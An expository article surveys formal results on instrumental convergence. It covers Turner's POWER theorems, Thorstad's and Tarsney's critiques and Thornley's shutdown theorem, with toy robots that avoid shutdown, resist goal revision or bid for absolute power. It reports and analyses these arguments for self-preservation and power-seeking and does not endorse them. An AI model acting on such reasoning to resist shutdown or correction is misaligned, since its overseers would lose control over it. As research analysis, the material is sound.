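# Which agent incentive results survive partial observability, embeddedness and self-modification

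## What do incentive results say, and what can a change of model alter?

In decision theory and in research on artificial agents, an incentive result is a theorem about what a rational agent has reason to do, given a formal model of the agent and its surroundings. According to the best-known results and the arguments behind them, agents with very different goals will keep their options open, avoid shutdown, acquire resources and preserve their goals. These tendencies are instrumental, meaning that the agent need not value survival or wealth in itself, only something that survival or wealth helps it achieve. Most of the theorems assume an idealised agent that acts optimally, sees the full state of its world and stands outside that world. Real agents have partial views, live among other agents and run on hardware that somebody can open. Whether the conclusions hold for them depends on which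 assumptions each proof needs.

### The claims before the theorems

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses the word "drives" for tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI system of any design will show unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the same argument, gives the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it scores any course of action that ends in shutdown very low and acts to prevent it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that the robot would seek money, because money buys chess books and tutors. It would also resist an engineer who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

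Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later argued that self-protection follows if an agent's goal is to play good chess and being off means playing none. Both premises are modelling choices. If the goal were about something else, or the off state scored well, the argument would no longer support self-protection.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), a philosophy paper, gave the argument its general form and its usual name, instrumental convergence. It argues that achieving certain intermediate goals makes success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different circumstances, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent whose final goal concerns the future has reason to preserve itself if, by surviving, it could help achieve that goal. It also has reason to preserve its final goals, because a future self with the same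 goals will keep working for them. Bostrom considers this in a sense more fundamental than survival, since software that can copy itself may lose little when one copy ends. Agents also have reason to acquire resources because, with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) criticises the inference from "would help" to "will pursue". Thorstad treats these as separate claims and regards the second as much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and trade them off. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because fairness and other people's welfare also count. The objection is weaker against a formal model in which a single function represents everything the agent cares about and the analysis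 finds what maximises it. The conclusion then depends on the assumptions about that function.

Omohundro and Bostrom also listed exceptions to goal preservation, which already involved features that simple models omit. Omohundro attributed all of his to the fact that a machine stores its goals physically in the world. A robot short of memory may delete the parts of its goals that it never expects to use. A robot whose rivals can read its goals may add a desire to retaliate even when this leaves it worse off, to deter attack. Similarly, Bostrom described an agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trade with it. He also warned that other powerful agents complicate the convergent reasons in ways nobody yet fully understood.

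### One building, four models

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its policy is the rule that gives its action for every history or state it may face. A modelling frame is the set of choices that define a formal model: what the agent observes, what its goals range over, who else acts, and whether anything can change the agent. We can compare the frames using the example of a robot in a building with a hall, a workshop and a store. The robot has an off-switch, and a caretaker sometimes comes to press it.

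In a Markov decision process (MDP), the robot sees the full current state, and state and action together fix the odds of the next state. Take four states: the robot is on and in the hall, on and in the workshop, on and in the store, or off. From any room it can stay, walk to another room, or submit to the switch. Off is a terminal state, meaning that every action there leads back to it. A reward function R attaches a number to each state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the rewards that come later. The value of a policy is the expected total of

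R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the starting state, s₁ the next, and so on. An optimal policy makes this total as large as possible. Suppose the workshop pays 1 per step, every other state pays 0, and γ is 0.9. A robot that starts in the hall, walks to the workshop and stays there collects 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 9. If it submits to the switch at once it collects 0. Move the reward from the workshop to the off state and the two figures change places.

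Rewards that add up step by step are a special kind of goal. More generally, a utility function can score whole outcomes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works in this more general setting, with a finite tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy yields a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. Omohundro argued that agents should behave this way because incoherent preferences leave them open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste resources driving in circles. Bostrom was less sure, since an agent that doesn't expect to meet a savvy bookmaker loses little by being somewhat incoherent. Tarsney is also sceptical of such arguments. Expected-utility maximisation is therefore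 best read as a substantial assumption of the models.

Now suppose the robot can no longer see the caretaker. The caretaker's location becomes part of the state, and the robot hears only footsteps, which could come from either side of the door. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP with a set of observations and a rule for how likely each observation is in each state. The policy can no longer use the state directly, so it has to use the action-observation history, the sequence of everything the robot has done and heard. In some models, the policy can use only the observation history, which leaves out the robot's actions.

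In a game, the robot and the caretaker each have a utility function and choose a policy, and the outcome depends on both policies. If the robot bolts the hall door, the caretaker can cut the power at the mains. An MDP can represent that response only with fixed probabilities, whereas in a game it depends on what the caretaker wants and expects. Which policy is optimal for one player therefore depends on the other's policy, and theorists often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

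In the MDP, the POMDP and the ordinary game, the robot is a dualistic agent, meaning that it stands outside its environment and nothing in the environment can alter its policy. Even the off state leaves the policy intact and only makes every action equally useless. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. If the robot is embedded, its program sits on a computer in the store, where a leak can damage it and the caretaker can rewrite it. The robot may also edit the program, which is self-modification, an action that changes the agent's own future policy or utility function. The robot's reasoning also takes place inside the building it has to reason about.

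### Three meanings of "incentive"

Authors often use this vocabulary to prove different kinds of statement. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves statements about how many reward functions make an action optimal. Optimal policies "tend" to take an action when it is optimal for most reward functions. An orbit is the set of reward functions obtained from one reward function by permuting which outcomes receive which values, and "most" means most members of every orbit. In the robot's building, a reward of 1 on a single state has an orbit of four. Staying on is optimal for three of these reward functions, and being off is optimal for the fourth. The count gives every member the same weight, though Turner and colleagues grant that some may be likelier than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

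A second research programme holds the goal fixed and examines an agent's incentives over a particular variable. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the variable is whether the caretaker presses the switch. The robot carries out its chosen action, but this one variable takes the value it would have had if the robot had chosen differently. The robot has a control incentive over the variable if, under every optimal policy, some such substitution would change expected utility. The definition covers only influence the agent actually has. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) adopted it because, under an earlier definition, a chess program had an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation even when the program could not cause it.

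"Incentive" can also refer to one agent's strict preference between lotteries. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem of this kind by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The agent's shutdown button has some default probability of being pressed, which the agent can lower or raise. Thornley proves that the agent will reliably act to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. Suppose the chance of a press is 0.5 by default, 0.1 if the agent tries to prevent it and 0.9 if the agent tries to cause it, and that the future is worth 4 to the agent after a press and 10 without one. The expected value is then 9.4 for trying to prevent a press, 7 for leaving the button alone and 4.6 for trying to cause a press.

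Thornley's theorem uses six assumptions, most of them standard, such as transitive preferences and planning backwards from later choices. The sixth, which is easier to dispute, is that the agent cares only about the lotteries that follow, not about whether it has tampered with the button. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent with a strong aversion to tampering with its own button.

These statements do not imply one another. A count over goals does not determine what any given agent prefers. The robot rewarded in the off state belongs to the same orbit as the robot rewarded in the workshop, but it goes straight to the switch. A count also does not establish a control incentive. Turner and colleagues count an action as optimal for a goal when at least one optimal policy takes it, so a robot that values all four states equally counts towards both staying on and submitting. Everitt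 and colleagues require their condition to hold under every optimal policy, and this robot does not meet it.

A control incentive has no direction, so a robot that gains from being off and a robot that loses from it can both have a control incentive over the switch. It also has no size, and Everitt and colleagues say that their results do not help compare the strength of different incentives.

Even a strict preference for an act that prevents shutdown need not involve a control incentive. Suppose the robot wants only a warm hall and bolts the door against the draught. The bolt also keeps the caretaker out. The robot strictly prefers the lottery in which nobody reaches the switch, but the hall stays warm whether the robot is on or off, so the switch doesn't affect anything it values. Everitt and colleagues exclude such side effects from their definition. Draught-proofing the hall would remove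 this robot's reason to bolt the door, but the chess robot would still want the caretaker kept out.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Turner and colleagues proved their results only for optimal policies in finite MDPs. They expected the key conclusions to generalise, but left partial observability to future work. Testing that expectation requires changing one modelling choice while keeping the others and the meaning of "incentive" fixed, then checking whether the conclusion keeps its direction, weakens, reverses or can no longer be stated. If two choices change together, it is unclear which one affected the result.

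Making the agent less patient does not by itself reverse the conclusion. Turner and colleagues prove that, given a certain symmetry in the environment, keeping options open is optimal for most goals at every discount rate. Other changes weaken the conclusion. Tarsney considers an agent whose goals an outsider knows nothing about, and compares two positions by the lotteries they make available. If one position offers every lottery the other does and more, the agent is strictly more likely to choose it. But the agent may be no more likely to choose the larger set if that set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one rather than the smaller one itself. Suppose one door gives a robot a 1/2 chance of ending up in the hall, 1/3 in the workshop and 1/6 in the store. A second door lets it choose between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 for the same rooms and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. A robot that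 prefers the hall to the workshop takes the first door, and one with the opposite preference takes the second. An outsider who knows nothing about the robot's goals should therefore consider the two choices equally likely.

An agent's willingness to accept risk for a larger set varies in the same way. Tarsney shows that the agent may accept some risk when the larger set merely includes the smaller. A small enough risk is certain to be acceptable to every agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes only when the larger set extends beyond the smaller in every direction.

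Changing the model affects goal preservation more drastically. The robot's MDP cannot express this result, because the reward function is not part of the state and no action can change it. If the model instead stores the goal in the robot's memory, where an action can alter it, the chess robot's reasoning applies: the robot usually does better by its present goal if it leaves that goal alone. But if the caretaker can also act, and threatens to scrap the robot unless it accepts a revised goal, the same goal and reasoning lead the robot to accept. Omohundro describes cases of this form, including a defeated military system that would rather keep part of its goals than face complete destruction.

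## Why do most goals favour keeping options open in a fully observed world?

In the four-state building, staying on was optimal for three of the four goals that reward a single state. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for every reward function on a finite MDP, provided the environment has certain symmetries. Their proofs rearrange rewards, as a slightly larger building illustrates.

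The robot now starts at a charging dock. It can let itself be switched off, after which it stays off for good, or it can walk into a hallway. From the hallway it has to go on into the workshop, the store or the office, where it stays. The model fixes which of these six states lead to which but leaves the reward function open, so that we can ask how many reward functions favour each choice at the dock.

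### Counting visits

Turner and colleagues first translate each policy into a visit distribution, which lists the expected number of visits to each state, with a visit t steps from now counting as γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, if the robot submits to the switch, it makes 1 visit to the dock and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to the off state. If it heads for the workshop, the counts are 1 for the dock, 0.9 for the hallway and 8.1 for the workshop. The value of a policy is the sum of each state's count times its reward.

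The agent's options at a state are then the visit distributions it can bring about from there. If the robot could walk back and forth between the workshop and the store, it could alternate between them for ever, but no reward function would make that strictly better than all its other options. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and can ignore them in their results.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, averages over reward functions drawn from some distribution:

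POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the optimal value from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent collects it whatever it does next, so it reflects no control over the future. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total of later rewards into an average per step. Without it, the measure would tend to grow without limit as γ approached 1.

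Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is again 0.9. In the off state, the average optimal value is 5, of which 0.5 is the current reward. Dividing the remaining 4.5 by 9 gives a POWER of 1/2. In the hallway, the robot can pick the best of three rooms, and the best of three draws averages 3/4. The hallway's average optimal value is therefore 0.5 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.25. Subtracting the current reward of 0.5 and dividing by 9 gives a POWER of 3/4.

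These figures depend on the distribution. If the robot's reward is certain to be 1 in the off state and 0 elsewhere, the off state has the greatest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare states across the distribution's entire orbit, which is the set of all its permutations. They count how many permutations give one state more POWER than another and how many give it less. If the options at one state include a relabelled copy of the options at another, at least as many permutations give the first state more POWER as give it less, whichever bounded distribution the count starts from.

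### Why n copies give n/(n+1)

The same method shows which actions are optimal. The first case is a robot that maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future. The dock and the hallway no longer matter to it, because it passes through each only once. It compares four resting places: off, workshop, store and office.

If a reward function makes off strictly the best of the four, swapping the rewards of off and the workshop gives one that makes the workshop strictly best. Swapping back recovers the original, so different reward functions that favour off always turn into different ones that favour the workshop. Hence at least as many members of the orbit favour staying on as favour being off. This argument alone guarantees that staying on is optimal for at least half of every orbit.

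The building allows two further swaps, off with the store and off with the office. Each reward function that favours off now yields three that favour staying on. No function is produced twice, because the room with the highest reward identifies the swap. Staying on is therefore optimal for at least 3/4 of the orbit. A direct count gives the same share when all six rewards differ. There are 720 ways to assign them to the states, and off has the highest reward of the four states that matter in 180 of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 540. Ties can only raise this share, because an action that ties for best still counts as optimal.

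Turner and colleagues proved the one-swap version and asked whether more swaps would guarantee a larger share. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that they do in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. It contains n copies if there are n such swaps and each leaves the other copies in place. If the swaps also leave the agent's remaining options intact, the larger set is optimal for at least n/(n+1) of the goals in every orbit.

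The bound approaches 1 as the larger set grows. In the game Pac-Man, a player who survives the next move can reach thousands of resting states, whereas one caught by a ghost is stuck on the game-over screen. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal, under the average-reward criterion, for Pac-Man to die immediately. Turner's blog post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* gives a case where the bound is slightly loose. If dying leaves 2 resting states and living leaves 51, only 25 whole copies of the smaller set fit in the larger one, so the bound is 25/26. Turner conjectures that the true guarantee is 51/53.

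### Patient and impatient agents

The 3/4 result holds only if the robot is very patient. For average reward, Turner and colleagues need to compare only the long-run patterns in which an agent can end up. They prove that if there are at least two states where the agent could stay for ever, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere. The agent may still pass through such a state, as a robot may cross the middle of a room without settling there. But the off state is terminal, so an agent that enters it can't end up elsewhere. For most reward functions, it is therefore optimal to avoid shutdown.

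At an arbitrary discount rate, timing also matters, so the symmetry has to match whole visit distributions step by step. The building lacks this symmetry because the agent goes straight from the dock to off and stays there, but spends a step in the hallway on the way to any room. No relabelling of states turns one route into the other.

The failure can reverse the conclusion. When γ is 1/2, the one step in the hallway weighs as much as all the time in the room after it. If the six states have the rewards 0, −1, −10, −100, −1,000 and −10,000 in some order, the losses are so far apart that the robot should stay on only if off is worse than both the hallway and the best room. Off is worse than the hallway in half of the orderings, but in a tenth of that half, all three rooms are worse than off. Staying on is therefore optimal in 45% of the orderings and shutting down in 55%. With the same rewards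 and a γ close enough to 1, staying on is optimal in 3/4 of the orderings again.

Making the robot pass through a service bay to be switched off restores a guarantee at every discount rate. Swapping the bay with the hallway, and off with the workshop, now maps the route to off exactly onto the route to the workshop. Turner and colleagues' result for all discount rates then applies, so walking into the hallway is optimal for at least half of every orbit. The guarantee is one half rather than 3/4 because the three rooms share one hallway. When γ is close to 0, the optimal choice depends almost entirely on whether the hallway or the bay has the higher reward, and each does in half of the orderings.

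Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry conditions for results at every discount rate are hard to satisfy, and that the average-reward theorem covers many more environments. They note that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so for γ close enough to 1, but they leave the corresponding step for optimal actions to future work.

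The impatient robot also shows that the optimal action doesn't always seek POWER. Even at γ = 1/2, the hallway has more POWER than the off state in 3/4 of the orderings above, because POWER ignores the reward in the hallway itself. But that reward still affects whether entering the hallway is optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example that doesn't depend on impatience. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability only 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The first opens up one more place to settle, but is a detour for most reward functions.

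### What the proofs assume

All of these proofs use a finite set of states, since they count permutations. They also need the right symmetries, which chance can destroy. If the workshop door jams one time in ten and the store door one time in seven, the two rooms are no longer exact copies as destinations. In his post, Turner sketches an argument that an environment with nearly the right symmetries should nearly obey the theorems, but he does not prove it.

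The result applies to agents that follow an optimal policy in a fully observed world. The proof relies on the robot finding the new best room and going there after the rewards are swapped. A robot that can't tell the workshop from the store may have no policy that does this. POWER also idealises ability, because it is calculated from the best possible policy, whether or not the agent knows that policy. Turner and colleagues point out that under some policy the reader picks the winning lottery ticket, and this counts towards the reader's POWER. They define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about. Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting argument to many agents that don't optimise.

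The goals are reward functions on states, rather than on whole histories, and every permutation of a reward function must count as a possible goal. Designers often build rewards from a few features, such as the number of items collected, and they couldn't write down many of the permutations of such a reward. Weighting the permutations equally is also an assumption. Starting from a distribution over reward functions instead of a single one doesn't remove it, because every permuted distribution then gets equal weight.

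Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. They acknowledge that nobody yet formally understands whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others. The building contains no stock of resources and no second agent with its own policy.

### From most goals to actual agents

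In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad accepts the theorems but disputes what follows from them. Arguments that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe depend on the claim that many agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. This is stronger than the claim that many agents will want some power. Thorstad calls the stronger claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues that Turner and colleagues do not establish it.

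Part of the objection is that a tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people could not easily stop a machine that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the machine would try. The resource conjecture would help to explain this, but Thorstad finds little support for it in the theorems. An agent can keep its options open without taking everything, and disempowering humans might close some options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with. Seeking POWER also doesn't have to mean seeking power over anyone, since an agent that puts itself in the best position to save the whales is seeking POWER too.

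This seems right about what Turner and colleagues proved. The robot that walks into the hallway gains a choice of three rooms, and nothing in the model makes that gain a loss for anyone else. Turner and colleagues write that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Thorstad's other main objection is to the equal weighting. An agent maximises its own values, so counting permutations of them matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but barely changes the chance that Thorstad would have grown up to commit one. Likewise, an AI system with some capacity for moral learning, trained on reasonable data, does not need luck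 to acquire values that favour shutdown over harming people.

Suppose a training process produces robots in the building that rank being off highest nine times in ten. Nine in ten robots will then let themselves be switched off, although staying on is still optimal for 3/4 of the orbit. The orbit count still shows how selective the process must be. Equal weighting gives goals that rank off highest odds of one to three, and the process must raise those odds to nine to one. In Pac-Man, it might have to overcome odds of a million to one. Thorstad thinks ordinary learning is that selective. The theorems can't settle whether it is, because they don't model how an agent gets its goals.

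Turner and colleagues anticipated this point, writing that even designers who try to pick a good member of the orbit may find it hard to specify one that doesn't reward bad forms of power-seeking. In a comment under the blog post, Turner says he takes no view on which variants people will specify.

Turner (2022) draws stronger conclusions in a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. Turner argues there that the theorems suggest an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most agent goals conflict with human ones. Turner also predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. In a note added to the blog post in May 2023, Turner retreats a long way from these conclusions. Turner stands by the post's narrow technical claims but calls the post "practically irrelevant to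 alignment", because real policies are not optimal and a reward function is usually a signal for updating a trained system, not the system's goal. This criticism goes further than Thorstad's in one respect, since it questions whether the orbit contains the goals of trained agents at all.

Thorstad's remaining challenge uses the theorem to support the opposite of its usual conclusion. The challenge replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Replacing the robot's off state with ten dream states would make thirteen resting places, and staying out of Dreamland would be optimal for only 3/13 of the orderings.

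Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents really would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to prevent shutdown avoidance. A sophisticated agent might instead see that the dream states are all much alike and value them about as much as being off. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the fact that off is a single state is weak evidence that agents will avoid it.

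Turner's post covers part of this problem. If a modeller splits every outcome into the same number of finer ones, the ratio of outcomes where the agent lives to outcomes where it dies stays the same, and so does the bound. A commenter pointed out that splitting only one of these groups changes the ratio. Turner agreed and described the post as only the start of a theory of which redescriptions leave the results unchanged.

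## Do the results depend on how outcomes and goals are described?

Replacing one off state with ten dream states changes the result because the theorems depend on the number of outcomes, which need not be MDP states. Turner at first expected extending the theorems beyond MDPs to be very hard, but later concluded that they had never really been about MDPs. The proofs compare sets of lotteries, and an MDP is one way to generate such sets.

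### From states to lotteries

If outcome 1 has probability p₁ and utility u₁, and so on, a lottery's expected utility is

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

Turner allows an outcome to be a visit to a state, a whole trajectory or the receipt of a physical item. Visit distributions are a special case. Scaling the visits to add up to 1 gives a lottery over states, and the reward function serves as the utility function.

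The orbit argument of Turner and colleagues also applies to utilities over outcomes, with the same bound of n/(n+1) for n copies, because swapping the utilities of two outcomes works just like swapping the rewards of two rooms. The agent must choose from finitely many lotteries and maximise expected utility, but it need not see the state, and what happens next may depend on the whole past. For example, a robot that hears only footsteps behind a door still chooses between lotteries over what it will hear.

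A copy has to reproduce the probabilities exactly, so when observations are noisy, the swaps that the argument relies on may not exist. If the robot's actions determine every observation, each fixed policy leads to a single observation history, and any two histories can be swapped.

### Three kinds of goal

Suppose a robot has a keypad and a screen. It first chooses Off or On. After On, it presses 0 or 1 at each of three steps, and the screen shows each digit it presses. After Off, it can still press the keys, but the screen stays blank. If we draw the value of every outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, how often On is optimal depends on what we count as an outcome.

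If the goal depends on the whole observation history, there are eight outcomes after On, from 000 to 111, and one after Off, three blanks. Each of the nine is equally likely to have the highest value, so On is optimal with probability 8/9. If only the final observation matters, the outcomes are 0, 1 and blank, and the probability falls to 2/3. It is also 2/3 if the goal is the sum of a reward for each observation, because the robot can keep pressing whichever digit has the higher reward.

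If the goal ranges over action-observation histories, the keys that the robot presses after Off are also part of the outcome. Pressing 010 in front of a blank screen is a different outcome from pressing 111. There are eight outcomes after On and eight after Off, and On is optimal with probability 1/2.

| What the goal ranges over | Outcomes after On | Outcomes after Off | Chance that On is optimal |
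|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 8 | 1 | 8/9 |
| Final observations | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Action-observation histories | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

With ten steps instead of three, the first figure rises to 1,024/1,025 and the other two don't change. Turner illustrates the same gap with an agent that watches a small black-and-white picture and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips a particular pixel first, it "dies" and loses all influence over what it sees. With four pixels, about 3 × 10²⁹ observation histories are possible if the agent survives and only one if it dies. But survival allows only 16 final pictures, so for a patient agent whose rewards depend on states, the guarantee is 16/17.

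The tendency disappears when goals are defined over action-observation histories, because such goals can reward any behaviour. A robot that twitches forever is optimal for the goal that assigns 1 to a history of constant twitching and 0 to every other history. If we draw such a goal at random, the optimal behaviour will usually look random too.

However, the figure of 1/2 relies on goals that rank one series of useless key presses above another. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can also be applied to a restricted set of goals, and then a swap counts only if it produces another permitted goal. Suppose we permit only goals that don't depend on key presses with no effect on the screen. Exchanging everything after Off with everything after On would turn most of these into goals that do depend on such presses, so that swap no longer counts. The permitted goals are goals over observation histories,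 and the probability is 8/9 again.

An agent can also care about its actions in a milder way. Tarsney considers agents with an intrinsic aversion to seeking power and suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an intrinsic attraction is just as likely. Agents with such preferences might still choose more power on balance. This holds for the keypad robot if we add to its goal over observation histories a bonus for pressing On that is as likely to be negative as positive. If the bonus can be large, On is optimal less than 8/9 of the time, but still more than half the time.

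Another option is to weight goals by simplicity, on the assumption that simpler goals are more likely. A common rule gives a goal a weight of 2⁻ᵏ if its description takes k bits. Consider the nine goals that give 1 to a single observation history and 0 to the rest. Suppose a code describes the blank history by the bit 0, and any other history by the bit 1 followed by its three digits. The goal that favours Off then has a weight of 1/2. The eight that favour On have a weight of 1/16 each, or 1/2 in total, so they no longer form a majority.

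Commenters on Turner's work made this point more generally. Specifying one of N permuted goals takes about log₂N extra bits, so under a simplicity weighting the added length cancels the advantage of having N of them. A different code could favour either side, so the tendency may survive such a weighting, but counting permutations isn't enough to show that it does.

### Who decides what the states are?

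One commenter argued that POWER depends on arbitrary choices by the modeller. If a student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state, then no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The diagram of states becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, and if the rewards are independent draws, every state has the same POWER. Including the blog affects state rewards in the same way that counting useless key presses affected the keypad robot's goals.

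Turner once accepted that the theorems rest on subjective modelling decisions but later rejected this. Engineers decide what inputs an agent receives and what outputs it can produce, and the task determines how those outputs affect later inputs. If the next input depends only on the current input and output, these facts determine the MDP. The claim that Pac-Man's game-over screen is really an astronomical number of different states is therefore a claim about how the engineers encoded the game, and it is false for the ordinary encoding. Turner agrees that if it were true, most goals would favour dying immediately.

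Another commenter replied that this only moves the subjective choice to the interface. An engineer could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, being caught by the ghost, and surviving. Survival would then lead to one final state, just as death does, so most goals would not favour survival. Turner accepts that there is no single correct architecture. To predict what agents will do, we need beliefs about which architectures people will build and which rewards they will give each one.

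This seems a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it makes the strength of the tendency depend on an empirical forecast. It also doesn't solve Thorstad's Dreamland problem, because designers could build Dreamland, and the model would then really have changed.

Turner does not deny that if the state contains a complete log of the agent's actions, such as the unread blog, most reward functions on the enlarged states favour no particular action. The original reward functions are the ones that ignore the log, and they still tend to favour avoiding shutdown. The commenter found it absurd that a passive record, perhaps a tiny part of a huge world, could make the tendency disappear. Turner replied that the log is a strange one, because it must keep recording what the agent chooses even after an explosion has destroyed the agent. An ordinary security camera wouldn't do this, since a destroyed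 robot can no longer affect what the camera films.

Earlier in the same discussion, the commenter asked what the transition rule should look like if the modelled world includes the computer that runs the agent and that computer is switched off. An MDP gives the agent an action in every state, including states in which nothing is running that could choose one. For Pac-Man, Turner set hardware failures aside and treated the interface as fixed, but agreed that putting the computer inside the model complicates matters.

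The two tried to avoid the difficulty by keeping the computer outside the world and letting the agent's text appear in the world by magic. Turner argued that nothing that happens in this model can increase or reduce the agent's ability to produce text. So if each sequence of texts leads to its own state, most goals favour no particular text, even if the world contains people, money and computers. The commenter had in mind a sales chatbot whose reward is the money a customer pays, and pointed out that its best text might be one that takes over the world's computers. That may be true of this reward, but it doesn't show that most goals favour such a text.

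A sufficiently detailed state can act as a log even if nobody adds one. In a deterministic world with reversible laws, the complete present state determines the past, usually including the agent's actions. Rewards on complete states then behave much like goals over action-observation histories, and the tendency disappears. Turner notes that reversible laws aren't enough to remove the tendency if the agent can't see the full state. For example, a blank screen looks the same whichever keys the keypad robot pressed. In this respect partial observation can strengthen the result, because it merges outcomes that a complete description would keep separate.

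### Ranking positions when the environment is unknown

Tarsney asks what holds in every finite decision tree, so there is no need to choose which environment to draw. Tarsney's "random agent" breaks ties at random and has a utility function drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change the probability of an assignment of utilities, no range of assignments has probability zero, and the agent is certain not to value all outcomes equally.

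A way of ranking positions is weakly convergent if, given any two positions, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each requirement must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

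Tarsney treats a position as more powerful when it offers a wider range of lotteries. Convergence is strict if one position offers every lottery the other offers and more, but only weak convergence is guaranteed if it offers a relabelled copy of the other's set. Convergence is absolute if the position's set extends the other's in every direction, and strict if it extends a relabelled copy in every direction.

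Survival can fit the first pattern. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and Tarsney assumes, as an idealisation, that it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. This assumption fails for the keypad robot, because nothing it does after On will leave the screen blank for three steps. A robot that values a blank screen above everything else therefore chooses Off. If we add a third key that leaves the screen blank, the robot can get 27 histories after On, including three blanks in a row, and no goal over observation histories makes Off strictly better.

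Free information can't shrink an agent's options either, since the agent can always act as it would have without the information. Money or energy may even expand its options in a way that improves its chances whatever its goal is. Tarsney warns that this involves quite a bit of idealisation. Most real choices also involve trade-offs, and few positions offer everything that the alternatives do.

Tarsney proves that no measure of power that can rank any two positions is convergent, even weakly. Suppose a robot can use one of two machines to reach four destinations. The first machine lets the robot choose one destination to rule out, then sends it to one of the other three at random. The second lets the robot choose one destination to reach with probability 1/2 and gives each of the others a probability of 1/6.

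If the robot is easy to please, valuing three destinations at 1 and the fourth at 0, it gets 1 from the first machine and 5/6 from the second. If it is hard to please, valuing one destination at 1 and the rest at 0, it gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. An outsider may have no idea which destinations the robot likes, but needs to know how the values are distributed to predict its choice. Tarsney's conditions forbid these two distributions because they rule out most assignments of value, but permitted distributions can come as close to them as we like.

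One measure that Tarsney considers is the highest probability the agent could give each set of outcomes, averaged over all the sets. It gives the two machines the same score, although easily pleased robots all choose the first and hard-to-please robots all choose the second. POWER also gives every state a number, but only after someone specifies a distribution of goals. Tarsney concludes that any definition of power that ignores where an agent's goals come from will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

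The gaps in the ranking matter less for an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than absolute power for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power is almost as good, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly.

Even so, the agent may not try to get absolute power. Suppose a successful bid for it gives a robot its best outcome, worth 1, and a failed bid is worth 0. If the robot can expect 0.5 without bidding, it should bid when the chance of success is above 50%. If it can expect 0.95, the chance has to be above 95%. Tarsney thinks convergence may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like today's, where nobody comes close to absolute power and pursuing power is usually risky.

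### Biases from random desires

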